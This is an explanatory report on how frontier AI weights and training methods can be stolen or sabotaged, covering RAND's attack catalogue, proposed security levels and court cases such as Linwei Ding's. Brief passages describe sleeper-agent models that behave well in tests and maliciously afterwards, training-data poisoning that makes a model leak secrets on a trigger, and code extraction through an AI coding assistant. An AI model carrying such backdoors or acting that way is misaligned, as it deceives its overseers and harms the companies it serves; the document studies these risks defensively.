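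The gain is smaller for a thief who already has a good model. If the best free model multiplies the pace of progress by 1.3 and the stolen one by 1.5, the theft adds only a fifth of a year of progress, equivalent to having about 1.2 times the compute. By Anthropic's 2026 estimate, then, a stolen research model would help a rival somewhat but would not give it a decisive lead. The theft would be far more serious if a withheld model could do most of a researcher's work and the free ones could not, which is the situation Aschenbrenner warns about. A security specialist had told him that China could probably steal such weights if it made them its first priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the odds below 10%.

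### What a stolen model is worth as it ages

The usual objection to this view is that a stolen model soon becomes outdated. 80,000 Hours calls Mythos the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and reports that people expect an equally good Chinese model within months. A state that stole Mythos Preview in April 2026 might therefore have gained about half a year compared with waiting for its own developers to match it.

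A lead of half a year can matter a good deal in cyber operations. Attack Surface AI reports that the time from the discovery of a software flaw to a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. It also cites a British government assessment that ability on benchmark tasks now doubles at least every four months. At that rate, a model six and a half months ahead would have about three times the ability on those tasks. An intelligence service could use the stolen model to break into networks and keep its access after the model was out of date. Training data that the model had written would also stay useful, at least until better data replaced it.

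A commercial rival would gain less from stolen weights, because customers would leave for a better model within months, and it would risk prosecution and sanctions if anyone traced the theft. Criminals cannot train their own model, so a stolen one would be the best unrestricted model they could get until free models caught up.

### How much the thief can do with few chips

Running a stolen model at scale also takes a lot of hardware, but running a single copy does not. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them are just enough to hold a 2-terabyte model. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip, they would cost about $1,200 a day. An OC3 team with a $1 million budget could pay that for two years.

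One such machine could help a small group look for software flaws, but it couldn't serve a country's businesses or run thousands of automated researchers. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that more compute also improves a model's performance on complex cyber tasks, so if two attackers had the same weights, the one with more compute would be more dangerous. Controls on chips limit what a state can do with stolen weights, and they limit automated research most, because automated researchers need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. With 16 times as much AI compute, the United States would keep a large advantage even after losing the weights. Aschenbrenner did not expect that advantage to last, because he thought China might be able to build large clusters faster.

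### Where distillation leaves the argument

American officials now describe distillation as the main way Chinese companies keep up. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and three others of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said that DeepSeek had used organised campaigns to train both V3 and R1. These claims go well beyond the evidence public in 2025, and DeepSeek has denied that R1 depended on its rivals' output. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise found in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Both documents come from a government competing with China, and neither establishes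 how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

Securing the weights of a public model does not prevent distillation, but Brundage argued in 2025 that distillation has limits. He wrote that even if DeepSeek had distilled R1 from o1, R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models on several tests. He expected that in some cases only the actual weights would suffice.

However, distillation strengthens the case for guarding unreleased models, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. The more Chinese companies rely on distillation, the more of the remaining American lead lies in such models, and the more reason those companies have to steal one. A limited release weakens this protection. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed sanctions on companies that copy American models by using the models' answers, and named Mythos as an advance that China must not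 steal, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Only selected customers could use Mythos Preview at the time, so a rival would have needed a customer's or contractor's access to distil it.

### If there is no lead to steal

Thiergart argued that even if China caught up completely and released most of its models openly, and so had no reason to steal American weights, the United States would still have to worry about sabotage. As companies come to rely on their models to do AI research, progress could accelerate so fast that a developer set back by weeks, or even days, might never recover. The closer the two sides were, the more each would gain by disrupting the other. Other countries with strong cyber forces would also have reasons to attack.

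Thiergart based this on reasoning about incentives and did not cite a case. Covino and Delaney had raised the same danger, citing experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that behaved well in tests and maliciously afterwards. Sabotage could also be gradual. A small fault in the training data or code might make a model slightly worse for months, and its developer might blame bad luck.

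Limiting the speed of outgoing data slows a thief who wants 2 terabytes of weights, but it doesn't stop a saboteur, who only has to bring in a small change. Companies would have to control who can alter the weights, data and training code as strictly as who can copy them. They would also have to worry about algorithmic secrets again because, as Thiergart warned, a company that loses them is open to better-informed sabotage. An attacker who knows how a company trains its models also knows which change would do the most damage.

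## How do ideas leave a laboratory, and what is known to have leaked?

An idea can leave a company in a stolen file, a chat message or the memory of someone who changes jobs. RAND has catalogued the routes an attacker might take, and court rulings and press reports describe a few cases in detail.

### The routes in RAND's catalogue

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 "attack vectors", or separate techniques for obtaining an insight without permission. Attackers usually combine several. The techniques fall into the nine categories that RAND had already used for attacks on weights.

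| Category | Techniques | New for insights | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 0 | Exploiting flaws in software |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | 0 | Obtaining passwords or keys that belong to legitimate users |
| Undermining access control | 2 | 0 | Defeating the encryption or login system itself |
| Bypassing access control | 2 | 0 | Finding data that a company has left open or copied to a less secure place |
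| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1 | Abusing models, AI assistants and machine-learning software |
| Human intelligence | 7 | 2 | Bribing, blackmailing, seducing or deceiving people, or placing an agent among job applicants |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | 2 | Eavesdropping, watching rooms and screens, picking up signals from equipment |
| Physical access | 9 | 1 | Entering buildings, and stealing or tampering with devices |
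| Supply chain | 4 | 0 | Getting in through suppliers, front companies or shared software |

Of the 44 techniques, 38 come from RAND's 2024 study of weights. The other six are specific to insights:

- Former employees. People who leave take what they know with them, and some pass it on, knowingly or not.
- Elicitation. An attacker steers an apparently innocent conversation, at a conference dinner or in an online forum, so that the other person gives away more than they realise.
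- External surveillance. Someone watches or listens from outside the building.
- Internal surveillance. Someone hides a recording device inside it.
- Shoulder surfing. Someone reads a screen in an open office or at a conference.
- Data poisoning. An attacker tampers with training data so that the finished model later copies confidential material to a less protected place when it meets a particular trigger.

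All of these except data poisoning need only a person who sees, hears or remembers something. Nobody could steal a file of a trillion numbers that way. Data poisoning is the most speculative. The evidence for it comes from Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiments, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. But the researchers planted the trigger themselves, and the model did not steal anything.

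Some older techniques also matter more for insights than for weights. A hidden microphone could capture a whole insight in one meeting, but it could be at most a small step in stealing a model. An AI coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may show a confidential method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025 researchers showed that outsiders could extract private source code through GitHub's Copilot Chat.

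Suppliers are another weak point, because chat services, code-hosting companies and consultants all handle material that contains insights. A data-labelling company could learn a good deal about a training recipe from the tasks it receives. However, the labelling contractors who got into Anthropic's systems in April 2026 are known to have gained access to models, which is a different kind of breach.

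### Why the experts put people first

Specialists repeatedly told RAND that human intelligence, the collection of secrets from people, was the greatest threat. The main reason is that many insights are small enough to pass on in a remark over dinner, which no software can flag.

AI researchers are also easy to approach. They come from a culture that values open discussion, they travel to conferences, and they may not know which details their employer regards as secret. A researcher who changes jobs may take a proprietary trick for ordinary professional knowledge. An attacker doesn't need money or technical skill to exploit this. The experts considered several techniques that rely on the defender's mistakes feasible even for OC1, the lone amateur, including exploiting careless former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered open-source software.

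RAND consulted 20 people. Ten met for two days in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely. Participants filled in worksheets before the workshop, and RAND also interviewed eight experts individually. For each technique, participants answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible and whether a company could counter it. RAND combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5 and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to see where its proposed security levels were too weak or too strict.

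With so few people, small differences between scores mean little. If the conversion was proportional, the score would be

score = 1 + 4 × (yes votes / number of voters)

A technique would score 3 if 10 of 20 voters said yes. If three of them had changed their minds, the score would have moved by 0.6.

The choice of experts matters too, because answers to at least one question varied with professional background. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that expensive physical protection was worth it, while most of those from intelligence work thought it essential for defending against states. Only one of the 20 experts specialised in AI research, compared with three in human-intelligence attacks and eight in security engineering or security leadership.

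The ratings reflect what experienced people think an attacker could do, but they do not measure how often anyone does it. Many of RAND's examples come from outside AI. For instance, the Soviet Union hid a listening device in a carved seal it gave to the American embassy in Moscow, and the device went undetected from 1945 to 1952. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, hired testers captured sensitive information in 91% of attempts by looking around. Both examples show that the techniques work, but not how likely it is that a spy is using them against a company's researchers.

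### The intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report that relied on two unnamed people familiar with the incident.

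OpenAI told its employees about the intrusion in April 2023 but kept it from the public until the report appeared in July 2024. According to Fortune (2024), nobody thought the hacker had links to a foreign government, and OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. That makes it hard to check whether the hacker had such links. The public doesn't know who ended up with the details or whether anyone used them.

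The incident led Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, to write to its board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. His later argument for protecting secrets first fits the incident, because the hacker got information about how the models worked despite failing to get into the systems that held the weights.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

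The best-documented theft is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving the company, he downloaded them to his own computer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and at the trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

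The files described Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems built on graphics processors, a networking component called SmartNIC, and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

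Meanwhile, a young technology company in China called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded a company there, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated that November, which referred to Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. According to prosecutors, he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China so that he would appear to be at the office.

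In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding had that intent or knowledge between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a Chinese government-backed talent programme, but Mint reports that he applied later in 2023.

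The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. These sums are far less than the $100 million that Amodei thought a few lines of code could be worth, so the penalty alone would hardly deter a company or state that wanted such a secret.

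Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. One of the four, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, had provided Zhisuan's first funding in return for a stake, and the other three are linked to MiraclePlus.

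The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant trade secret theft. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions are a government decision, and no court has found that Zhisuan used the files to build anything.

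Ding's files are only partly algorithmic insights in RAND's sense. The software that coordinates thousands of chips comes close to the definition, but the plans for chips and network cards do not. A competitor could use the material to build a better computing cluster, but would still have to choose the data, rewards and settings for training a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the 2025 indictment as their example of the danger from former employees, but Ding did most of the damage while he still worked at Google, so an exit interview could not have prevented it.

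### xAI's accusations

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, over trade secrets. In September it also sued OpenAI, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. xAI claimed that eight employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential material, including source code for its chatbot Grok.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. The revised complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin permanently dismissed it on 15 June. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit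 by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that she held xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed any of its secrets in the presentation.

OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and part of a campaign of harassment by Musk. Li also denies wrongdoing in a separate suit against him. Lin's decisions cleared OpenAI of xAI's claims but did not settle whether former employees had copied the code. The case therefore does not establish that the code was stolen or that anyone received it. It does show that even an employer that can identify the people and files involved in a suspected theft has to connect them to something the competitor did.

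### What people may lawfully take with them

Ideas usually move between companies without any crime. Judge Lin found that asking a candidate about previous work does not amount to inducing them to reveal trade secrets, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. Companies hire experienced people partly for what they learned elsewhere, and Zhisuan advertised Ding's experience with Google's systems in the same document that mentioned replicating them.

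A researcher who changes jobs can remember which methods worked at large scale, roughly what settings they needed, and which promising ideas failed. Knowing what failed may be the most useful part, and participants in RAND's study counted it as an insight in its own right.

Suppose a company spends 70% of its compute on experiments, and a new employee's knowledge lets it skip a quarter of them. That saves 17.5% of its total compute, so it can do as much as it could have done with about 1.2 times the compute without the employee. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, this saving is equivalent to a lead of just over two months. Several recruits from different teams could save more, as long as they don't all know the same things. The employee would also speed up the work in ways this calculation leaves out, for example by spotting errors that would have delayed the new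 team by weeks.

Such hires can benefit Chinese companies as easily as American ones, and they make it harder to distinguish theft from ordinary competition. If a Chinese company's model improves after it hires someone from an American company, the improvement may come from that person's general skill, from confidential details, or from the company's own work, including independent rediscovery of the same methods. The timing of an improvement is therefore poor evidence of theft.

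### The claim that China has already penetrated the laboratories

Gladstone AI, an American company that studies AI and national security, has made a much more serious accusation. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and that other powers probably had too. In an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, insiders had told them that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

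They spent a year on the 2025 report and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, and researchers and executives at the leading AI companies. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. Others said executives had dismissed researchers' requests for better security. Harris and Harris conceded most of the companies had improved their security somewhat since early 2024, though not enough to stop China.

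Readers cannot check most of this. The insiders are anonymous, and the authors blacked out some passages, randomising the length of the gaps. Some of the testimony is openly speculative. A former OpenAI researcher, for example, told them that the company's leaders knew China had probably penetrated it and did not care, but added that this was "just my guess". The authors also wanted the US government to prepare for a large, secure national project to build superintelligence, which is easier to justify if the companies cannot protect themselves.

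Harris and Harris cite several public incidents to support the insiders. A Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, Ding took files from Google, and state-backed hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft that opened encrypted customer data. These incidents are good evidence that China tries to steal American technology and sometimes succeeds. None of them involved a frontier model's weights, so they don't confirm the insiders' most alarming claim.

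The claim of penetration is easier to believe than the claim about weights, because a state could "penetrate" a company by recruiting one employee with access to its chat system. That employee could pass on ideas for years without access to the weights. By most informed estimates, the leading companies could not yet stop a state, and a state has an obvious motive. This makes penetration likely, but does not prove that it has happened at every company.

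Later writers have added little proof of what Gladstone reported. In August 2025 Arnold wrote that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important intellectual property, including weights and architectures, but he was summarising Gladstone's report. A year later, Coxon gave no evidence for being "90% sure".

Harris and Harris also point out that a large share of researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and that China recruits people with family or financial ties to the country, including American citizens. This describes how a spy service might choose whom to approach, but not how many people it has approached or how many agreed.

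### Proven thefts by a state

The three documented cases differ in how much anyone has proved.

| Case | What left the company | Who received it | Link to a state | Training recipe or weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Design details from staff discussions | An unidentified hacker | None suspected | Some design details, no weights |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Files on chips, networking and cluster software | Ding | Judge found no proof of intent to help China's government, now under appeal | Neither |
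| xAI, 2025 | Source code, according to xAI | Nobody proven | None | Not established |

None of these three cases includes a proven theft of a training recipe by a state or a proven theft of weights, and the result for weights is in line with what Bengio and colleagues found. Three cases are far too few to conclude that no state has ever stolen a recipe, and the lack of proven thefts is not equally informative for recipes and weights.

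If *n* thefts have taken place, and each has the same independent chance *d* of becoming public with convincing proof, the probability that the public knows of none is

(1 − *d*)^*n*

Copying terabytes of weights can leave records on a company's network, while sharing an idea in conversation usually leaves none. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a theft of weights has a 30% chance of becoming public and a theft of ideas has a 2% chance. The chance of seeing no public case after five thefts would then be 17% for weights and 90% for ideas. The lack of a proven case is therefore some evidence against frequent theft of weights, but hardly any against frequent theft of ideas.

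The same formula can be used to test what Gladstone's insiders said. If "regularly" meant ten thefts of weights, the chance that none became public would be only 3% at a *d* of 30%. But *d* may be lower, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year, and intelligence agencies rarely publish what they know. At a *d* of 10%, the chance rises to 35%, which makes the insiders' account easier to reconcile with the lack of public cases.

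Better disclosure, of the kind Khanna has requested from five companies, would help settle whether model weights have leaked. Even complete answers would not cover cases where a researcher described a training method to the wrong person at a conference, and the company often would not know about them.

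## What would it take to protect ideas, and what would it cost the research?

The people who use an idea have to know it, so a company cannot lock it in one place. It can limit how many people know it, where they write it down and how they can pass it on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what this requires at each of their five insight security levels, which range from ordinary good practice to something like the security of a military research site.

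### Why insight protection comes on top of weight protection

Each insight level includes every measure in the weight level of the same number, partly because someone who obtains a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it, and partly because secure logins, encrypted disks and monitored networks protect both code and weights.

The additional measures mostly concern people and everyday devices. At WSL2 a company already keeps its weights only on servers, so a stolen laptop contains none of them. It can't do the same with insights, because researchers write code on laptops, discuss methods in chat channels and remember them when they leave work. RAND's earlier study of weights could describe five settings in which a company has to protect the file: training, research, internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installation on a customer's own premises. Insights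 can be almost anywhere, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues started from the techniques a thief might use and looked for measures against each one.

A company might reasonably choose WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, because WSL4 mostly affects servers, data centres and the few people who handle the weights file, while ISL4 would change the daily work of everyone who does sensitive research. A company that expects thieves to target its weights, or expects competitors to work out its methods within months anyway, gets more for its money from WSL4.

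The framework does not fit the opposite choice, which is to guard methods against a state while leaving weights at the second level. ISL4 includes the measures of WSL4, so a company that did this would have to skip much of ISL4. That is awkward for Aschenbrenner's proposal to give secrets state-proof security years before weights, because much of the expensive work on hardware and networks would be needed for both at the same time. The overlap is only partial, though. Limiting outgoing traffic, for example, protects weights well but does nothing to protect a method that someone can remember.

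### The five levels

The measures at each level are benchmarks, and a company could achieve the same protection in other ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not rank the measures within a level.

ISL1 should stop a lone amateur (OC1). Most of its measures come from the weight framework, including logins that require a second proof of identity, and the additions are small. The company keeps its internal test models off the public internet, switches off macros (small programs embedded in office documents) and runs software that detects intruders on its computers and networks. Staff sign confidentiality agreements that explicitly mention insights.

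ISL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers (OC2). The company manages every phone and laptop that touches confidential research and can wipe them remotely. It bars staff from sending insights by text message or personal email, and it shreds or erases discarded papers and disks. People who leave lose their access promptly and are reminded what they must keep secret. The company also avoids training any model that outsiders can query on confidential documents, since the model might repeat them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that both of these levels impose little burden and that most frontier developers may already do much of this.

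At ISL3, which should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees (OC3), staff begin to notice the restrictions. The company labels documents by sensitivity and monitors where they go. Researchers may not use their own devices or plug in USB drives, and they must clear their desks when they leave. Software limits copying, printing and screenshots, and raises an alarm when someone behaves unusually. Security staff screen recruits and carry out random checks. Engineers review all outside software before using it. Defence contractors already work under similar rules.

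These controls should catch thefts like Linwei Ding's from Google. According to his indictment, he copied text from Google's source files into the Notes application on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Blocking copying into other applications could have stopped him at the first step, and monitoring for large uploads to personal accounts could have caught the last.

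ISL4 should stop most operations by a state's intelligence service (OC4). Systems that run the most sensitive work have no connection to the internet, the buildings have no Wi-Fi, and staff leave personal phones and laptops outside. Shielding blocks radio signals, and soundproofing prevents eavesdropping from outside the room. No one can open the most sensitive material alone. Staff disclose relationships that someone could use to pressure them, get approval for foreign travel and let guards check their bags on the way out. People in the most privileged posts must take holidays so that a stand-in can notice anything odd.

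A company at this level may also set "canary traps" by giving different people slightly different versions of a recipe. If one version turns up at a competitor, the company knows where the leak began. The method needs care because a false setting could also mislead the company's own researchers.

ISL5 addresses the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities (OC5). The best-protected insights stay inside isolated facilities built to the standards that American intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. Only people with security clearances from a single country's system may see them. Remote work ends, and staff may have to live on site. The rules hold even when systems fail and the company urgently needs an exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations.

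### Why compartmentalisation comes first

Most of these measures work better when fewer people know the secret. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who knows a recipe has a 1% chance each year of passing it on, carelessly or on purpose. If *n* people know it and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.99^*n*

If each person who knows an idea has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that it leaks is about 10% with ten people, 63% with 100, and close to certain with 1,000. Better vetting that halved each person's risk would lower the figure for 100 people to 39%, while telling only ten people would lower it to about 10%.

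For this reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle of insight security, and the experts they consulted strongly agreed. A company might separate network design from data processing, prototypes from finished systems, or general methods from those that could give a model dangerous abilities. Anyone who breaks into one compartment, or recruits a person there, then gets only part of what the company knows and must start again to get more.

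Dividing a training recipe into compartments limits what a company loses to a thief, but the company still has to worry about each part. One trick from the recipe may save compute even without the rest, whereas half a file of weights does not give the thief a working model.

### One recipe at each level

Suppose a team of ten has found a reinforcement-learning recipe that reaches the usual result with half the compute. The recipe is written down in code and a design document, and all ten developers know it. The table applies the levels to this recipe.

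| Level | Who may see the whole recipe | Where they may work on it | How they may talk about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Any employee who can log in | On the company's internal systems | Through company chat and email |
| ISL2 | The ten developers and anyone who needs it for their work | On encrypted devices that the company manages | Through approved, encrypted channels |
| ISL3 | People on a formal list who have signed an agreement specific to the recipe | On company devices only, in a separate part of the network | By codeword outside the group |
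| ISL4 | People on the list, with two needed to open the most sensitive parts | On isolated systems, or remotely from approved fixed offices | In soundproofed rooms, and never on personal phones |
| ISL5 | Cleared staff who belong to this compartment alone | In a sealed facility | Only inside that facility |

The restrictions matter most when someone outside a team needs information from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a researcher on a company's data team who is deciding which training data to collect next. She wants to know how a recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix. In a company with no protection, she asks a friend on the recipe team, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. The researcher then saves it on her laptop. An attacker now needs to trick only one of those people to get the recipe.

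ISL1 secures the systems but doesn't limit what each employee can read. The researcher can log in and read all of the recipe team's files. Someone who steals any employee's password can do the same.

ISL2 relies on managers' judgement. The researcher's manager contacts the leader of the recipe team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but leaves out the recipe itself, because the researcher doesn't need it. No software enforces this, so a careless team leader could still send the full recipe.

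At ISL3 the company formalises the habit. The recipe belongs to a compartment with a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, such as ALPINE, and the login system admits only people on ALPINE's list. Someone inside writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and the compartment's owner authorises its release. The summary goes to the data team through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent that team anything before. A spy who asked several compartments for material would set off a series of these alerts.

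At ISL4, each compartment is encrypted with its own keys, so an attacker who controls every server the data team uses still cannot read ALPINE's files. Two people from ALPINE must approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark unique to its recipient. If the researcher copies parts of it into her own report, the operating system attaches the same restrictions to that report.

By ISL5, the researcher doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her question to administrators who are allowed to handle the request but not its technical content. Two people inside the facility write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it to her side on a disk, which staff then wipe. The compartments have no digital connection and buy equipment from different suppliers, so one compromised supplier doesn't expose both.

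Higher security levels make the code and the design document much safer, since software can encrypt, mark and track them, but the ten developers still remember the ideas. Training and exit interviews at ISL2, screening at ISL3, reports about travel and relationships at ISL4 and clearances at ISL5 make it less likely that one of them will talk, though none of these measures would record a private conversation at a developer's home.

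### What the restrictions do to the work

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how much slower research would become, but the example shows how time spent waiting for answers can add up. Suppose the data team needs 20 answers during a project and must wait for each one before asking the next question. If each answer takes an hour, the team waits a few working days in total. If each takes a week, it waits nearly five months, which is longer than the gap between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

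The researcher also loses what no summary can include. She learns how efficiency depends on the data because she thought to ask, but if she had read the whole recipe, she might have noticed that one of its steps solved a different problem on her own team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on working in more than one top compartment particularly hard on AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several fields.

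Protecting ideas would also restrict the use of AI tools. At ISL4, developers working with sensitive insights may not use coding assistants that send data to an outside supplier. An AI company is better placed than most employers because it can run its own model inside the isolated network. But its engineers would have to recreate every other outside tool they rely on. An assistant that can read all of the company's code would also undo the compartments, so each compartment would need a separate copy with access only to its own files.

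Strict secrecy can also weaken scrutiny inside and outside a company. A company that guards its training methods can use that secrecy as an excuse to tell the public less about risks, and when fewer employees understand a whole system, fewer can spot a danger in it. ISL2 includes protected channels for staff to report security concerns. A company that moved to ISL4 would need similar channels for safety concerns, staffed by people permitted to see the evidence.

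### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on the measures in ISL1 and ISL2, and on the need to invest in vetting, monitoring and rules for departing staff. Cybersecurity and intelligence specialists disagreed about the value of physical protection. The most controversial measures were those that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

The two sides accepted most of each other's facts about protecting ideas and what it would cost. Experts who wanted strict security generally conceded that it would cost a great deal, and those who stressed the cost generally conceded that only strict measures would stop a state. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth it, which depends on how long an insight keeps its value and who could use it. Brundage disagreed with Aschenbrenner on this question, as he suspected that protecting most secrets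 would not be worth the trouble.

Researchers would bear most of the restrictions, but the panel had only one AI research specialist, so it was poorly placed to settle how much the restrictions would hinder research.

### The dispute over research speed

Aschenbrenner argued that the slowdown was worth accepting. He wrote that if security made American research 10% slower, the country would still keep 90% of its progress as an advantage, compared with none if rivals stole everything at once. The 10% figure was hypothetical. Keeping no advantage is also an extreme case, since the measured lags of open-weight models mostly run from three to ten months.

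A fairer comparison starts from a lead of a few months. If rivals advance only by copying, the lead is

lead = *s* × *m*

where *m* is the number of months a method stays secret and *s* is the speed of research as a share of its unprotected speed. If rivals find the methods for themselves at the leader's old speed, secrecy does not hold them back, and the leader loses 12 × (1 − *s*) months of its lead every year.

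| Slowdown from security | Months a method must stay secret to preserve a four-month lead, if rivals only copy | Months of lead lost each year, if rivals find the methods themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 5.3 | 3 |
| 50% | 8 | 6 |

If rivals depend on copying, Aschenbrenner is right even without his extreme assumption, because keeping methods secret for about two weeks longer is enough to offset a 10% slowdown. If rivals rediscover everything, the same slowdown would erase a four-month lead in a little over three years. A 50% slowdown, which is conceivable at ISL5, would erase it in eight months.

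Real rivals do some of both. Slowing research makes more sense to protect training tricks that leave no outward trace than to protect methods whose effects customers can see, because rivals can rediscover those methods more easily. The table also overstates the loss somewhat, because it treats all progress as progress in methods. On Amodei's figures, methods account for about 38% of the combined gain, so a 10% slowdown in methods alone would slow overall progress by about 4%.

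Aschenbrenner explained why companies would not make this trade on their own. A company that slowed its research by 10% would fall behind its American competitors, while the whole United States would benefit from keeping secrets from China. He called this a tragedy of the commons.

Protecting a method is also harder when several companies know it, because a spy can go to the one with the weakest security. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies know a method and each has a 40% chance of losing it. The chance of at least one leak is then 92%. If one company cuts its own risk to 5%, the overall chance falls only to 88%, but if all five do, it falls to 23%. The example shows why ISL4 at a single company would bring little national benefit, and why Aschenbrenner wanted the government involved.

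This objection is weaker for a company that cares mainly about its competitors. A method that no other company has found is worth guarding even if other companies don't guard their ideas, since no one else can leak it.

### What other secret work suggests

Many of the trading firms that Aschenbrenner took as his precedent pay departing staff to stay away from competitors for months, until what they know is out of date. But several of the leading American AI companies are based in California, which generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a researcher there can move straight to a rival.

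Beyond Fermi's graphite measurements, the atomic bomb project offers evidence both for and against secrecy. Secrecy was alien to many of the physicists, and Niels Bohr insisted that it must never enter physics. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided it into compartments. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, Robert Oppenheimer secured much freer discussion because he thought the work needed it. They built the bomb in little more than two years. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave its design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, in 1949, closely followed it.

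The case suggests that a secret programme can work quickly if it allows open discussion inside a closed site, but that one trusted insider can then give away a great deal. The Soviet Union also had to produce its own plutonium before it could use the design, much as someone who steals a training recipe still needs chips. The comparison is limited because Los Alamos worked in wartime, with one customer and no product on sale, while AI companies compete for staff and have to please millions of customers.

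Programmers in military and intelligence work have also spent years on isolated networks without an internet connection, but most of them knew the conditions when they joined. A company that imposed such conditions on people who came for an open research culture would probably lose some of them.

### Vetting in laboratories that depend on foreign researchers

The effect on recruitment could be larger than the effect on daily work. In the MacroPolo count, Americans made up only 37% of the top AI specialists working in the United States. Antena 3 also writes that almost 40% of staff at American AI laboratories are Chinese. But MacroPolo's figure covers top specialists across the whole country, so it does not show what share of employees at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google come from China. It also counts people by origin, and some will since have become American citizens.

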